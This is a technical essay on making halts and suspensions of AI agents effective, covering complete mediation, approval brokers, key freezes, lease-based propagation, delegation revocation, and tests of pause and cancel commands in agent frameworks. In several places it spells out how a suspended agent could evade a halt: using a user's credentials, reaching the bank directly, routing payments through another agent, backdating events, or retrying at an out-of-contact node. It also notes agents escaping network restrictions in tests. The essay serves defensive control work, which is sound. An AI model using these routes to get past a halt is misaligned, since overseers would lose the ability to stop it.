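Refusal can deprive an auditor of evidence. If a suspended agent keeps acting and honestly reports what it does, the node discards those reports, which cover the period the auditor most needs to understand. The node could avoid this by writing and signing its own event, which states that it refused a submission from the invoice agent at 10:05 and includes a copy. The rule against accepting a suspended agent's events still lets the node record the attempt. Moloch's check returns the same type of error for a suspension as the module returns for a badly formed declaration, so a program that counts attempts by suspended agents would have to read the text of the error message to tell them apart from ordinary mistakes.

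### Complete mediation

For a refusal to prevent an act, the act must be impossible without the node's approval. Security engineers call this condition complete mediation, which means that every action passes through an admission check. Write $S(a)$ if the agent behind action $a$ is suspended when $a$ comes up for checking, $P(a)$ if the action passes the check, and $E(a)$ if it takes effect. A correct check and complete mediation are then two separate claims:

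$$S(a) \Rightarrow \neg P(a) \qquad\qquad E(a) \Rightarrow P(a)$$

Only the two together give the result that the finance director wants:

$$S(a) \Rightarrow \neg E(a)$$

Moloch's registry can establish the first claim. The second depends on how the company has set up everything around the agent, so no code inside the ledger can establish it. It is also much harder to confirm, because the company must show that no other route exists.

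Credentials are probably the most common problem. If the agent has the password to the company's bank account, it can make payments without a node's approval. Docker claims that in most deployments an agent has no identity of its own and logs in as an existing user, with all of that user's permissions, so other systems record its actions as the user's. Docker sells controls for this problem, so it has an interest in describing it as widespread, but the problem is serious for a halt wherever it occurs. If the invoice agent logs in to the bank as the finance director, the bank can't refuse the agent without also locking her out of the account during the emergency. An agent needs its own credentials, and preferably a node or another trusted program should hold them so that the agent never sees them.

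Complete mediation also requires restricting the agent's network access. If the agent's computer can connect to the bank directly, the agent can bypass the node with a stolen password or one the company forgot about. The company should allow that computer to connect only to the node. This restriction may not hold, because OpenAI's agents got around similar ones in the July 2026 tests.

Tools are harder to restrict because some can do almost anything. A company can easily check a tool that only pays invoices, but a web browser or command line lets the agent do whatever a person could do with it, including opening the bank's website. Another agent can also serve as a tool. If the suspended invoice agent asks the travel-booking agent to pay a supplier, the event arrives with the travel-booking agent's signature and is accepted. Suspending the invoice agent therefore requires limiting who else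 can make supplier payments.

Few companies will achieve all of this for every agent, and an agent that only summarises documents probably doesn't need it. It makes most sense for actions that are expensive and hard to reverse. A company could reasonably route every payment an agent makes through a node and still let that agent read the company's public website freely.

### Approval before execution

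*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent can't carry out actions itself. The design is for agents that manage cloud servers, but the invoice agent can illustrate it. The agent proposes a payment, and a program turns the proposal into a contract that states exactly what will happen and to which account. An approval service, called the airlock, checks the contract against the company's policies and the available evidence. If the contract passes, the airlock signs a certificate for it. A separate program, the broker, checks the certificate and makes the payment using credentials that the agent can't access.

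A halt acts at both points. Let $d$ be a domain, meaning a group of actions such as all supplier payments, let $C$ be a contract and $\Omega$ a certificate. The first rule forbids new approvals in a suspended domain, and the second forbids the broker to act on a revoked certificate:

$$\text{Suspended}(d) \Rightarrow \forall C \in d,\; \text{Admit}(C) = \text{False}$$

$$\text{Revoked}(\Omega) \Rightarrow \text{Execute}(\Omega) = \text{False}$$

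Suppose ten approved payments are waiting at the broker when the finance director orders a halt. She has to suspend supplier payments so that the airlock can't approve an eleventh, and revoke the ten existing certificates, which would otherwise stay valid. Moloch's registry has an equivalent only of suspension, because it has no approvals that are given now and used later.

Each certificate includes an epoch, a number that rises at each halt, so that the broker can reject many certificates at once. If ten certificates were issued in epoch 7 and the halt starts epoch 8, the broker rejects all ten because the numbers no longer match. It doesn't need a list of the individual payments. The broker also rejects expired certificates. Neither rule can reverse a payment that the broker has already made. In that case, the design only marks the certificate so that staff can look for a way to compensate.

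He and Yu give action classes, services and regions as examples of domains, whereas Moloch suspends agents. Suspending all supplier payments would stop the travel agent from taking over the invoice agent's work, but it would also stop a well-behaved agent that pays other suppliers. Suspending only the invoice agent would leave the well-behaved agent running, but the travel agent could still take over the invoice agent's work. A company would probably want both options.

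When the broker can't find out the current epoch, for instance during a network failure, its response depends on an action's likely consequences. It refuses moderate and high-stakes actions, such as rolling back a deployment or changing a firewall, but the rule doesn't require it to refuse minor ones, such as restarting a service that stores no data. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as the system classifies actions correctly. In the prototype's evaluation, automatic classification led to the approval path human experts had chosen in 96.8% of cases. Some of the other 3.2% may have been classified too cautiously, but any action wrongly classified as minor could go ahead during an outage even if somebody had already ordered a halt.

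The measurements come from five runs through the same 500 contracts, for a total of 2,500 attempts. On one workstation, the broker typically took 0.15 milliseconds to verify a certificate, so checking before every action seems to add little delay. A new epoch reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds in 95% of cases, though all the brokers were on that machine. The prototype simulated the actions instead of carrying them out on real cloud services. He and Yu list a version without revocation checks as a comparison, but they don't report how many outdated certificates it would have let through. The results contain little evidence about how well a halt would work against an agent that was trying to get around the checks.

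The guarantee also assumes, as He and Yu state, that the controlled services accept changes only from the broker. This assumption amounts to complete mediation. If an old administrator password still works, the agent can use it to bypass the broker while both rules still hold.

### A freeze at the signing key

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency. Mediation is easier in this setting because money can't leave an account without a signature from the right key. The design puts the key, the spending rules and the list of frozen agents in one isolated program. The agent can send that program requests but can't read its memory or ask it to sign arbitrary data.

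The owner can freeze an agent at any time from a phone or browser extension. The signing program then refuses every new action by that agent and rejects any requests that were waiting for the owner's approval. The freeze also survives a restart, which fills the gap in Moloch's registry. The program has to keep the freeze in storage that the agent can't write to, which for a web application rules out the browser storage that the agent's own page uses. The program accepts an order to freeze or unfreeze only if the owner has signed it.

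AESP also handles false labels better, because an agent can't get a payment through by calling it something else. The signing program reads the recipient and amount from the payment it is about to sign and ignores what the agent claims about them. If it can't interpret the payment, it sends the request to the owner.

Partial halts are riskier. Wang lets an owner give an agent several spending policies, and the program approves a payment if any one of them allows it. Suppose the finance director removes a suspicious supplier from the agent's daily policy but forgets that the policy for urgent repairs also includes it. The agent can still pay that supplier. Moloch's default is safer in an emergency because `check_resource` refuses if even one suspension covers the supplier's account, whatever other permissions the agent has.

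A freeze doesn't recall payments the agent has already signed and released. Money in escrow stays with the third party holding it until delivery, and existing allowances, which are standing permissions to draw on an account, remain in force. The owner has to revoke these separately with the system that holds the money.

Wang acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the agent can reach the signing functions directly, and that an attacker who controls the owner's phone defeats the whole design. The software has 208 tests, some of which cover the freeze. The article also describes an evaluation with 1,500 simulated requests but leaves the results to a later report. Those requests test the spending rules, and no category covers requests from a frozen agent, so even good results would give little direct evidence about the freeze.

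### Gateways, endpoints and networks

Many companies can't redesign their payment system around a broker or a signing program. They can still add a switch at a gateway (a server that passes on the agent's tool calls), on the endpoint (the computer that runs the agent) or in the network. The table compares these places with the designs above, using the invoice agent as the example.

| Where the halt acts | What it can refuse | What it leaves uncovered |
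|---|---|---|
| Audit log, as in Moloch | New records from the agent | Payments that don't need a record |
| Broker, as in He and Yu | New approvals and unused certificates | Services that accept changes from elsewhere |
| Signing key, as in Wang | New signatures | Signed payments, escrow and allowances |
| Gateway | Chosen tool calls, such as payments | Connections that bypass the gateway |
| Endpoint | Programs on that computer | Copies and tasks on other computers |
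| Network | Connections to chosen addresses | Actions through addresses that remain open |

A gateway is usually the best place for a partial halt because it can read each request. It can block payments and still let the agent look up invoices. But it can only block calls routed through it, and an agent with a command line and a bank password may be able to make payments without it.

A switch on the endpoint can stop the agent's whole program, including its command line and browser, but it can't stop a payment the agent has already scheduled at the bank. If a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the customer may have no endpoint to control.

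Blocking a network connection works even on tools that nobody remembered to list, which makes it a good backup for the gateway. However, most traffic is encrypted, so a simple network filter can detect that the agent is contacting the bank but not whether it is reading a balance or sending money. Blocking the bank's address stops both. The agent may also be able to send the payment through another server, if it can reach one that is still allowed to contact the bank.

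For the invoice agent, the most useful first step is probably to set up a separate bank login that only the gateway holds, and to ask the bank to accept supplier payments only from that login. The gateway can then block a payment by refusing it, wherever the agent is running. A network rule that blocks the agent's computer from the bank would add protection if the login leaked. The finance director should also be able to cancel the login at the bank herself, in case the gateway fails.

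## Getting the halt to every node

In the invoice example, server C kept accepting the suspended agent's events for four minutes because a failed network link delayed the suspension order. Even if C runs a correct admission check on every event, its registry contains no suspension until the order arrives, so the agent's events pass.

C also can't detect the missing order from silence, because weeks may pass without an emergency, and C receives nothing whether no suspension was issued or the link lost one. The company can have a central server send each node a short signal, called a heartbeat, every second. When the heartbeats stop, C can detect that it has lost contact, but it still can't determine whether it has missed an order while the agent's next payment is pending.

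### Refusing honest agents or accepting suspended ones

Gilbert and Lynch proved in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* that no design avoids this problem. They consider a single stored value that clients can read or change through any node. The value is consistent if every read that begins after a change finishes returns the changed value or a later one. It is available if every request to a working node gets an answer. Here, the value records whether the invoice agent is suspended. The finance director's order changes it, and each admission check reads it.

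The proof imagines a network split, or partition, and takes four steps:

1. Divide the nodes into two groups and let the network lose every message between them.
2. The finance director suspends the agent through a node in one group. Because the system is available, her change finishes, although the other group receives nothing.
3. The agent submits an event to a node in the other group. That node has to check whether the agent is suspended and, again because the system is available, it has to get an answer.
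4. The node has received exactly the messages it would have received if nobody had suspended the agent. It therefore gets the same answer, "not suspended", and the system is inconsistent.

Gilbert and Lynch prove the same result even for nodes whose clocks all run at the same rate, on a network that either delivers a message within a known time or loses it. But a node with a clock can detect a lost message. If a message takes at most $t_{msg}$ to arrive and a node takes at most $t_{local}$ to process it, a node that has waited $2t_{msg} + t_{local}$ without getting a reply can conclude that the network lost a message. A system with clocks can therefore give correct answers whenever the network works and outdated ones only when it fails. Without clocks this is impossible, because a node can't tell a lost message from a slow one.

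While C is out of contact, it can either refuse events from every agent, which stops the suspended agent but also all the honest ones that depend on C, or rely on the last information it received, which lets the suspended agent keep paying. A company can choose differently for different actions, as He and Yu's broker does, but for each payment C has to do one or the other. Refusing seems right for supplier payments, which can usually wait four minutes, but it could be wrong for an agent that pages doctors in a hospital.

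### A central check on every request

In the simplest design, one central server keeps the list of suspensions. When the agent submits an event to A, B or C, that node queries the central server to check whether the agent is suspended and waits for the reply.

AgentValet's *Suspend or reactivate an agent* describes a proxy that handles an agent's requests and checks the agent's status each time, so the vendor promises "no propagation delay". A suspended agent's signed credentials still verify, but the proxy denies the request before checking any permissions, and the audit log records the suspension as the reason.

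The promise holds except for a delay of roughly the time one message takes to travel, usually a fraction of a second. In the invoice company's system, the central server could reply "not suspended" a millisecond before the finance director's order arrives, and the node would then act on an outdated reply.

Checking with a central server delays every event by a round trip, and all agents stop if the server fails. The company can reduce this risk by running several copies of the server and requiring a majority of them to agree. If the network splits, nodes that can reach a majority of the copies continue, and the others refuse all events.

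Gilbert and Lynch describe a variant in which a node uses its last known answer when the central server doesn't reply in time. They note that it can return outdated answers when the network loses messages. Using the last known answer also gives an attacker a reason to block C's link, because the suspended agent could then keep paying through C. If C refuses events whenever it gets no reply, blocking the link only stops C.

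### Orders pushed to every node

In another design, each node keeps its own list of suspensions, and the central server sends each new suspension order to every node. Events therefore don't have to wait for a remote reply. A halt requires one message to each node and one acknowledgement back, and it usually arrives in a fraction of a second.

Gilbert and Lynch describe a careful version of this. The central server numbers each change in sequence, sends it to every node, and resends it to any node that hasn't acknowledged it. The numbers stop an old order from overriding a newer one. If the suspension is order 41 and the order lifting it is 42, B ignores a delayed copy of order 41 that arrives after order 42. A node that receives order 43 straight after order 41 can also detect that it missed order 42 and request it.

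The acknowledgements tell the finance director which nodes have confirmed the halt. If C hasn't, she can send somebody to unplug it.

Gilbert and Lynch prove that this version has a property they call Delayed-$t$ consistency. Once the network has gone longer than $t$ without losing a message, every later check reflects all orders given before that period began. This limits how long C takes to catch up after its link returns, but the suspended agent can keep making payments through C for as long as the link is down.

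### Leases

A lease is permission that expires unless somebody renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server allows changes to that file only if the workstation approves. If the server can't reach the workstation, it waits until the lease expires and then makes the change.

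For a halt, the lease can be a node's permission to accept a particular agent's events:

1. Server C asks the central server for a lease on the invoice agent and receives one for 30 seconds.
2. C accepts the agent's events without asking again and renews the lease before it runs out.
3. The finance director suspends the agent. The central server stops renewing its leases and pushes the order to every node.
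4. A and B acknowledge the order. C doesn't, because its link is down.
5. C's lease expires, and C refuses the agent's events although it never received the order.

In step 3, the central server has to stop renewals immediately. Under a similar rule in Gray and Cheriton, the server grants no new leases on a file while a change to it is waiting, because otherwise the holders could keep renewing and the change might never happen.

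Unlike the file server, the central server shouldn't wait for every lease to expire before putting the halt into effect. A and B can refuse events as soon as they receive the order, but nobody can claim that all nodes have stopped until C's lease runs out. The finance director can then treat C as stopped without having heard from it, which wouldn't be possible with pushed orders alone.

This depends on C's clock. A node can use a lease for less time than the server grants, because the lease takes time to arrive and the clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton calculate the usable term as

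$$t_c = \max\big(0,\; t_s - (m_{prop} + 2m_{proc}) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where $t_s$ is the term the server grants, $m_{prop}$ is the message's travel time, $m_{proc}$ is the time it takes to send or receive a message, and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for clock error. If delivery takes 0.1 seconds and the allowance is 0.5 seconds, C can use a 30-second lease for 29.4 seconds. If C's clock runs slower than the allowance covers, C keeps accepting payments after the central server has counted it as stopped, and nobody gets a warning.

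Leases save most of the messages that a central check needs. Using file accesses recorded on one workstation, Gray and Cheriton found that a 10-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies up to date to 10% of what a check on every access required. Their model also allows an estimate for agents. If $N$ nodes each receive $R$ requests a second, renewals take about

$$\frac{2NR}{1 + Rt_c}$$

messages a second. With five nodes at 10 requests a second each, checking every request takes 100 messages a second. A 30-second lease needs about one message every three seconds, and a 5-second lease needs about two a second, so even the short lease is cheap.

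The main drawback of a short lease is that honest agents stop sooner when the network fails. With a 5-second lease, a six-second interruption can make C refuse every agent. The lease length limits how long any agent, suspended or honest, can continue at a node that has lost contact.

The central server may lose its list of leases when it restarts. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy is for the server to store only the longest term it has granted and, after a restart, to wait that long before allowing any change. For a halt, the server should push the order as soon as it restarts, but it shouldn't report an unreachable node as stopped until that term has passed.

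### A halt ordered by consensus in the log

Nodes that share a log have to agree on the order of its entries, which they do through a consensus protocol, often by voting on each new block of events. The company can put halts in the same log. If block 500 contains the invoice agent's suspension, any events from that agent in later blocks are invalid, and every node that reads the log in order gets the same result when it checks those events.

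The halt takes effect when the block containing it joins the log, which may take a fraction of a second or several minutes, depending on the system. Agreement on every event takes a lot of work, but a ledger that already requires it can add halts with almost no extra work.

If the five nodes decide by majority and one loses contact, the other four continue and the isolated node can't add anything to the log, including a halt order. If the finance director's computer can reach only the isolated node, her order can't take effect and the agent continues through the other four. She therefore needs a way to submit the order to any of the nodes.

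The node that assembles a block decides what goes into it, so a compromised node could leave out the halt or put ten payments ahead of it. The company can limit this by having every node apply the halts in a block before considering the events.

In some ledgers, only nodes on an approved list can produce blocks, an arrangement called proof of authority. This suits a company that knows its own servers, but it doesn't determine what happens when the network splits. In some proof-of-authority systems, approved nodes take turns adding blocks without waiting for a majority, so both sides of a split may continue. When the link returns, the nodes keep one side's blocks and discard the other's. A halt recorded only on the discarded side would disappear unless somebody submitted it again. A company should test this case before relying on such a ledger for halts. Moloch's emergency module contains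 no code for getting nodes to agree on a halt, so any such agreement has to come from another part of the ledger.

### How many events get through

The number of events that nodes accept from an agent after its suspension is at most

$$N_{late} \le \sum_i r_i d_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rate at which the agent submits events to node $i$, and $d_i$ is the time between the declaration and the moment that node starts refusing them. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a paper on withdrawing authority that agents have passed to one another, suggest a similar budget. They multiply an agent's rate of operations by the lifetime of its permission plus the propagation delay.

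Suppose an agent sends 10 requests a second to each of five nodes. Four of them receive the halt within 0.2 seconds. The fifth has just renewed a 30-second lease when it loses contact, and its clock may let the lease run 0.5 seconds too long. The bound is

$$4 \times 10 \times 0.2 \;+\; 10 \times (30 + 0.5) = 8 + 305 = 313$$

With a 5-second lease it falls to

$$4 \times 10 \times 0.2 \;+\; 10 \times (5 + 0.5) = 8 + 55 = 63$$

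If each event releases a $200 payment, the shorter lease reduces the maximum loss from $62,600 to $12,600. Almost all of the loss comes from the fifth node, so halving the delivery time to the other four would prevent only four events. If the fifth node subtracted the clock allowance from its lease, as in Gray and Cheriton's formula, the bound with the longer lease would be 308 events.

The same assumptions apply to every design in the table: the fifth node stays out of contact for four minutes, the central server's replies take up to 0.2 seconds, and a halt takes two seconds to be added to the log.

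| Design | Messages in normal operation | Events accepted from the suspended agent | Time the fifth node refuses honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central check | 100 a second | Up to 8 | 240 seconds |
| Pushed orders | None | Up to 2,408 | None |
| 30-second lease | 1 every 3 seconds | Up to 313 | About 210 seconds |
| 5-second lease | 2 a second | Up to 63 | About 235 seconds |
| Consensus | Agreement on every block | Up to 80 | 240 seconds |

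The 5-second lease looks like a good compromise for the invoice agent. Compared with the longer lease, it removes four-fifths of late payments, and honest agents lose only 25 more seconds of service at one node.

These figures assume that the agent keeps sending a fifth of its requests to each node. Many programs automatically try another server after a refusal. If all 50 requests a second go to the fifth node, it could accept nearly all of them until the lease runs out, and the total rises to about $50 \times 30.5 = 1{,}525$. The formula should therefore use the highest rate that a node would accept from the agent, rather than the agent's usual traffic. If each node accepts no more than 10 events a second from any agent, the bound returns to 313.

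### Late events, false dates and clocks that disagree

Suppose the invoice agent signs a payment two seconds before ten o'clock, but a slow connection delivers it to server A three seconds after ten, by which time the agent has been suspended. Server A should go by the arrival time and refuse the payment, because the agent writes the signing time itself. If nodes accepted late events with early dates, a suspended agent could keep making payments by dating them all 09:59. Going by arrival time does mean that server A refuses some legitimate payments, which somebody has to resubmit after the halt.

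Moloch's check takes the current time as an input, so the node decides whose time to use. As explained above, an agent may get past a temporary suspension by dating an event after the suspension ends. Backdating the event doesn't help, because the function compares the time only with the suspension's end, not its start. A payment dated 09:59, or even last March, still counts as coming from a suspended agent. This is useful when a new event arrives, but a node rechecking old blocks may wrongly refuse valid events even if it supplies their original dates.

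False dates can also mislead an auditor. A disconnected server C that hasn't received the halt could accept a payment at 10:03 that the agent has dated 09:59. When C reconnects and its events are merged with those from other servers, the payment appears to predate the emergency. C should therefore record its own time of receipt next to the agent's date.

Nodes can also end the same suspension at different times. Moloch's registry calculates the end time by adding the duration to whatever time the node supplies when it records the suspension. If each node supplies its own current time, a one-hour suspension ends at 11:00 on server A, which recorded it at 10:00, but at 11:04 on server C. The company could instead send every node a fixed end time of 11:00, but clock errors would then matter more, because a server whose clock is two minutes fast would lift the suspension at 10:58.

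Until the halt reaches every node, some nodes will accept the agent while others refuse it, and an agent that retries will find one that accepts. On a shared ledger, one node may also put the agent's event in a block that another node rejects as invalid, and their copies of the log may then no longer match.

### Log positions and epochs

Nodes can avoid these disagreements by using the order of the log instead of their own clocks. Let $p$ be an event's position in the log, $s$ the position of the agent's suspension and $l$ the position of the entry that lifts it, with $l = \infty$ if nobody has lifted it. The nodes refuse the event if

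$$s < p < l$$

Every node with the same log gets the same result, whether it checks the event immediately or a year later. A suspension can still have a time limit, as long as the nodes read the time from the blocks they have agreed on. They also need a rule for rejecting a block whose timestamp is obviously wrong.

Moloch's log could support this, but its suspension entries contain only times. Each entry would also need the halt's block number, and the check would need the event's block number. These changes to the module would be modest, but the program that accepts events would also have to change to supply the correct number.

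Epochs like those in He and Yu's certificates can help even when no shared log orders the events. Suppose the invoice agent prepares a duplicate payment in epoch 7 and the payment gets stuck in a queue. The finance director suspends the agent, which starts epoch 8, and lifts the suspension the next day. When the queue resumes, a check that looks only for active suspensions finds none and lets the duplicate through. A check on the epoch rejects it because the payment relies on permission from epoch 7. This works only if the agent can't edit the epoch number, so the issuer has to sign it.

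A node that hasn't received epoch 8 will still accept a permission from epoch 7. But if another agent presents C with a genuine permission from epoch 8, C can detect that it missed a halt and stop accepting payments until it catches up.

A log position has no meaning outside its log. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a central ledger that retires an epoch at one definite point, while each outside provider sets up its own barrier. An order approved before the halt can reach a provider after the ledger has retired the epoch but before the provider's barrier is in place. The protocol therefore never treats a timeout or a network split as proof that an agent has stopped. If it has no other evidence, it reports the result as indeterminate.

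### Agents that have passed on their work

The agent may also have delegated part of its work to other agents. Suppose the finance director has authorized the invoice agent, which allows a currency agent to convert foreign invoices. The currency agent allows a quote agent at an outside bank to reserve exchange rates. The payroll agent, which the head of HR controls, also uses the currency agent. The finance director suspends the invoice agent and has to decide whether the other agents should stop too.

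Liu and colleagues represent such permissions as arrows in a graph. Their rule is that an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of permissions leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the finance director. Write $\text{reach}(G)$ for all agents that such paths reach in the graph $G$. If somebody withdraws the permission $e$, the agents that should lose their authority are

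$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

These are the agents for which every path used $e$. If the invoice agent's permission to the currency agent ends, no agent loses authority, because a path through payroll remains. Without that path, both the currency agent and the bank's quote agent would lose their authority.

Two common shortcuts stop either too much or too little. Cancelling everything downstream of the withdrawn permission would also stop currency conversion for payroll. Cancelling permissions only within the company's own systems would miss the quote agent at the bank, which should also stop if the invoice agent was its only source of authority.

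Liu and colleagues tested these approaches on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 320 tests, somebody withdrew one permission from a shared agent that still had another. The exact rule always kept the agent running, while cancelling everything downstream always stopped it. In 880 other tests of single withdrawals, an agent in another organisation should have lost its authority, but cancelling within one organisation always missed it. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the tests show that the shortcuts fail when agents share work in these ways, but not how often companies' agents do so.

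When several halts are in force, a node has to remove all the withdrawn permissions from the graph before it works out which agents are still authorised, even if the orders arrive an hour apart. Suppose the company withdraws both the invoice agent's and payroll's permissions to the currency agent. Either withdrawal alone would leave the currency agent authorised through the other path, so a program that calculates the two cases separately and combines the results would stop no agents, although the currency agent has lost both sources of authority. Across 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated graphs, calculating each withdrawal separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

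The rule determines which agents keep their authority, but not which of their tasks should continue. The currency agent may still have ten conversions waiting from the suspended invoice agent. Zhu and Wang warn that letting such a shared agent carry on unchanged can launder withdrawn authority. Their protocol records which source of authority each task relies on, and lets the task continue only if it switches explicitly to an independent source that is sufficient on its own. The currency agent could then finish payroll's conversions and drop those for the invoice agent. If the company suspects that the currency agent's key has been stolen, it should suspend that agent entirely, whatever other permissions it has.

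Liu and colleagues leave delivering the order to other systems. *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a way to deliver it. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that has not become an internet standard. Its design uses signed permissions, called mandates, and a registry that records which mandate each new one came from. When somebody revokes a mandate and all its descendants, the registry marks them all as revoked in a single indivisible step. A coordinator then sends the order to each running session. The coordinator should set a deadline of no more than 30 seconds if all the sessions are in one network region.

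If a session doesn't acknowledge the order within 30 seconds, the coordinator treats it as revoked for not responding and records its state as unknown. A person then has to review what the session did. But changing a record doesn't stop an agent at a node that has lost contact. The agent may keep running past the deadline unless the component that approves its actions can read the updated registry.

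Sato's draft also lets an operator revoke one mandate without revoking its descendants. A finance director who chooses this option in a hurry would stop the invoice agent but not its helpers.

Some products don't recall permissions they have already issued. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes a gateway that gives agents tokens, signed permissions that other services accept. Suspending an agent blocks new delegations to it, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire, even after permanent revocation, which the documentation calls a "permanent kill switch". The tokens are stateless, meaning a service can check one by its signature and expiry date without checking whether anybody has suspended the agent.

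Such a token is in effect a lease that nobody can end early. If it has an hour left and the agent makes 10 requests a second, one service could accept 36,000 requests after the halt. With five minutes left, it could accept 3,000. GDP Labs recommends short lifetimes, which a company has to set before an emergency because it can't change the lifetime of a token that an agent already has. Alternatively, it could put a proxy like AgentValet's in front of the services, so that a valid token alone doesn't give a suspended agent access.

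## What pause and cancel commands leave running

Developers often build an agent on a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and calls its tools. Frameworks have their own stop commands, which let a developer make the agent wait for a person's approval, cancel a run (one execution of the agent's task) or set a time limit. These commands don't always do what their names suggest, so a payment may still go through after the finance director clicks "reject" or "cancel".

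In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause and cancel commands in six open-source frameworks. In every framework, at least one command let an action take effect after it should have been stopped. The paper is a July 2026 preprint whose sole author, Sajjad Khan, is an independent researcher in London and also built the repair it evaluates.

### What a stop should guarantee

Khan judges each action at its commit point, the moment after which the tool that performs it can no longer withdraw it. For a payment, this is roughly when the bank receives the request. Calculating the amount or waiting for a connection doesn't count. His "barrier contract" has four clauses:

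| Clause | Command | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Pause for approval | No action that the pause covers takes effect before the decision |
| B2 | Rejection | A rejected action never takes effect |
| B3 | Resume | Each action takes effect at most once |
| B4 | Cancel or timeout | Once the caller learns of the stop, no further action from the run takes effect |

All four are safety properties, so a run that waits forever for a decision satisfies them.

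No framework defines this contract in a formal specification. Khan infers it from the commands' names, the documentation and advice to developers. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". He takes this to mean the whole graph of steps, not one branch, though someone else could read it more narrowly. He leaves the maintainers to judge whether each mismatch is a bug or a design choice.

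### Tests without a model

The tests, which Khan calls probes, contain no AI model, because the stop commands belong to the framework and a model would only add randomness. Each probe is the smallest workflow that could break one clause. An ordinary function stands in for the tool and writes a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, so each result either is one or isn't. Every result was the same in at least three computing environments.

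### An action during an approval pause

A framework can run several branches of an agent's work at once. Suppose the invoice agent asks for approval of a payment and, in the same step, emails the supplier that the money is on its way:

- 10:00:00: The agent requests approval, and the framework suspends that branch.
- 10:00:01: The other branch sends the email.
- 10:03:00: The finance director rejects the payment, but the supplier already has the email.

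Khan calls this a sibling leak, because the two branches belong to the same step. He found it in every framework that can request approval before an action. A faster decision wouldn't help, because the framework finishes the step before returning control to any program that could deliver the decision. In one demonstration, the leaked action was a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

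He then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find which actions still take effect during a pause. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request did. None of the 331 actions on parallel branches in later steps did, nor did the 363 that came after the request on its own branch. A pause in LangGraph therefore lets the current step finish and then stops the whole run.

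This also makes it a poor way to stop one task among several. On the forum of LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a reply in the thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow* explains that a single run can't be partially interrupted and recommends a separate run for each long task. The finance director could then stop one task and leave the rest alone, but she would need a complete list of runs to stop them all.

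### An action repeated on resume

Now suppose that one step pays an invoice and then asks the finance director whether to mark it as settled:

- 10:00: The step pays the supplier and asks its question. LangGraph saves the run and pauses.
- 10:05: The finance director approves.
- 10:05: LangGraph restarts the step from its first line and pays the supplier again.

Khan found this in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, whose documentation warns that steps start again. Three other frameworks avoid it by recording completed work.

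A developer might want the step to check whether it is resuming and, if so, skip the payment. Anthony, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, asked on LangChain's forum for a supported way to do this, and the reply was that none exists. He had found an internal flag, but LangGraph also sets it when it retries a step after an error. He mentions splitting the step instead, so that the payment finishes in one step and the approval request comes in the next. In all 1,000 of Khan's random workflows, the step with the approval request ran again, but each action that had already finished in another step took effect only once, which suggests that splitting the step works in ordinary use.

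### An action after cancellation

A cancelled run can leave a tool working in the background:

- 10:00:00: The payment tool starts and waits for a slow connection to the bank.
- 10:00:02: The finance director cancels the run, and her screen shows it as cancelled.
- 10:00:05: The connection opens, and the tool sends the payment.

Khan calls such leftover work an orphan. Orphans occurred in all five Python frameworks when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution. Cancelling made the framework stop waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. When he instead wrote the tool as an asynchronous function, which hands control back to the framework while it waits, cancelling stopped it in the three Python frameworks where he tested this version. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous version kept running, because the language can't interrupt a promise, its mechanism for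 work that finishes later. The finance director sees the same "cancelled" message in every case.

CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a more informative cancel command in a framework outside the six. The caller can cancel immediately, after the model's current reply, or after the current tool calls finish. The command reports whether the cancellation succeeded, timed out and became immediate, or came after the agent had already finished. Waiting for tool calls to finish leaves fewer actions half done, but it allows the fifth duplicate payment to complete.

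### An action after a timeout

A time limit can fail in much the same way, and here the misleading message may do more harm than the late action:

- 10:00:00: The payment tool starts with a ten-second limit.
- 10:00:10: The framework reports a timeout.
- 10:00:12: The bank receives the payment.
- 10:05:00: A colleague who saw the timeout pays the invoice by hand, and the supplier receives the money twice.

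Khan calls the late action a timeout zombie. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects its built-in time limit on a synchronous tool because it couldn't stop the tool, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the action has taken effect, so the caller waits past the deadline, but no action follows the report. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program. Their failures therefore reflect a common way of using the frameworks more than the frameworks themselves.

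### Results by framework

In the table, "yes" means that the failure occurred.

| Framework and version | Acts during approval pause | Repeats on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes, with an outside time limit |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
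| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes, with an outside time limit |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes on a worker thread | No, but it reports the timeout late |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

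The sibling leak appears in five frameworks but only four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript port of LangGraph. CrewAI asks a person for feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause where this leak could occur.

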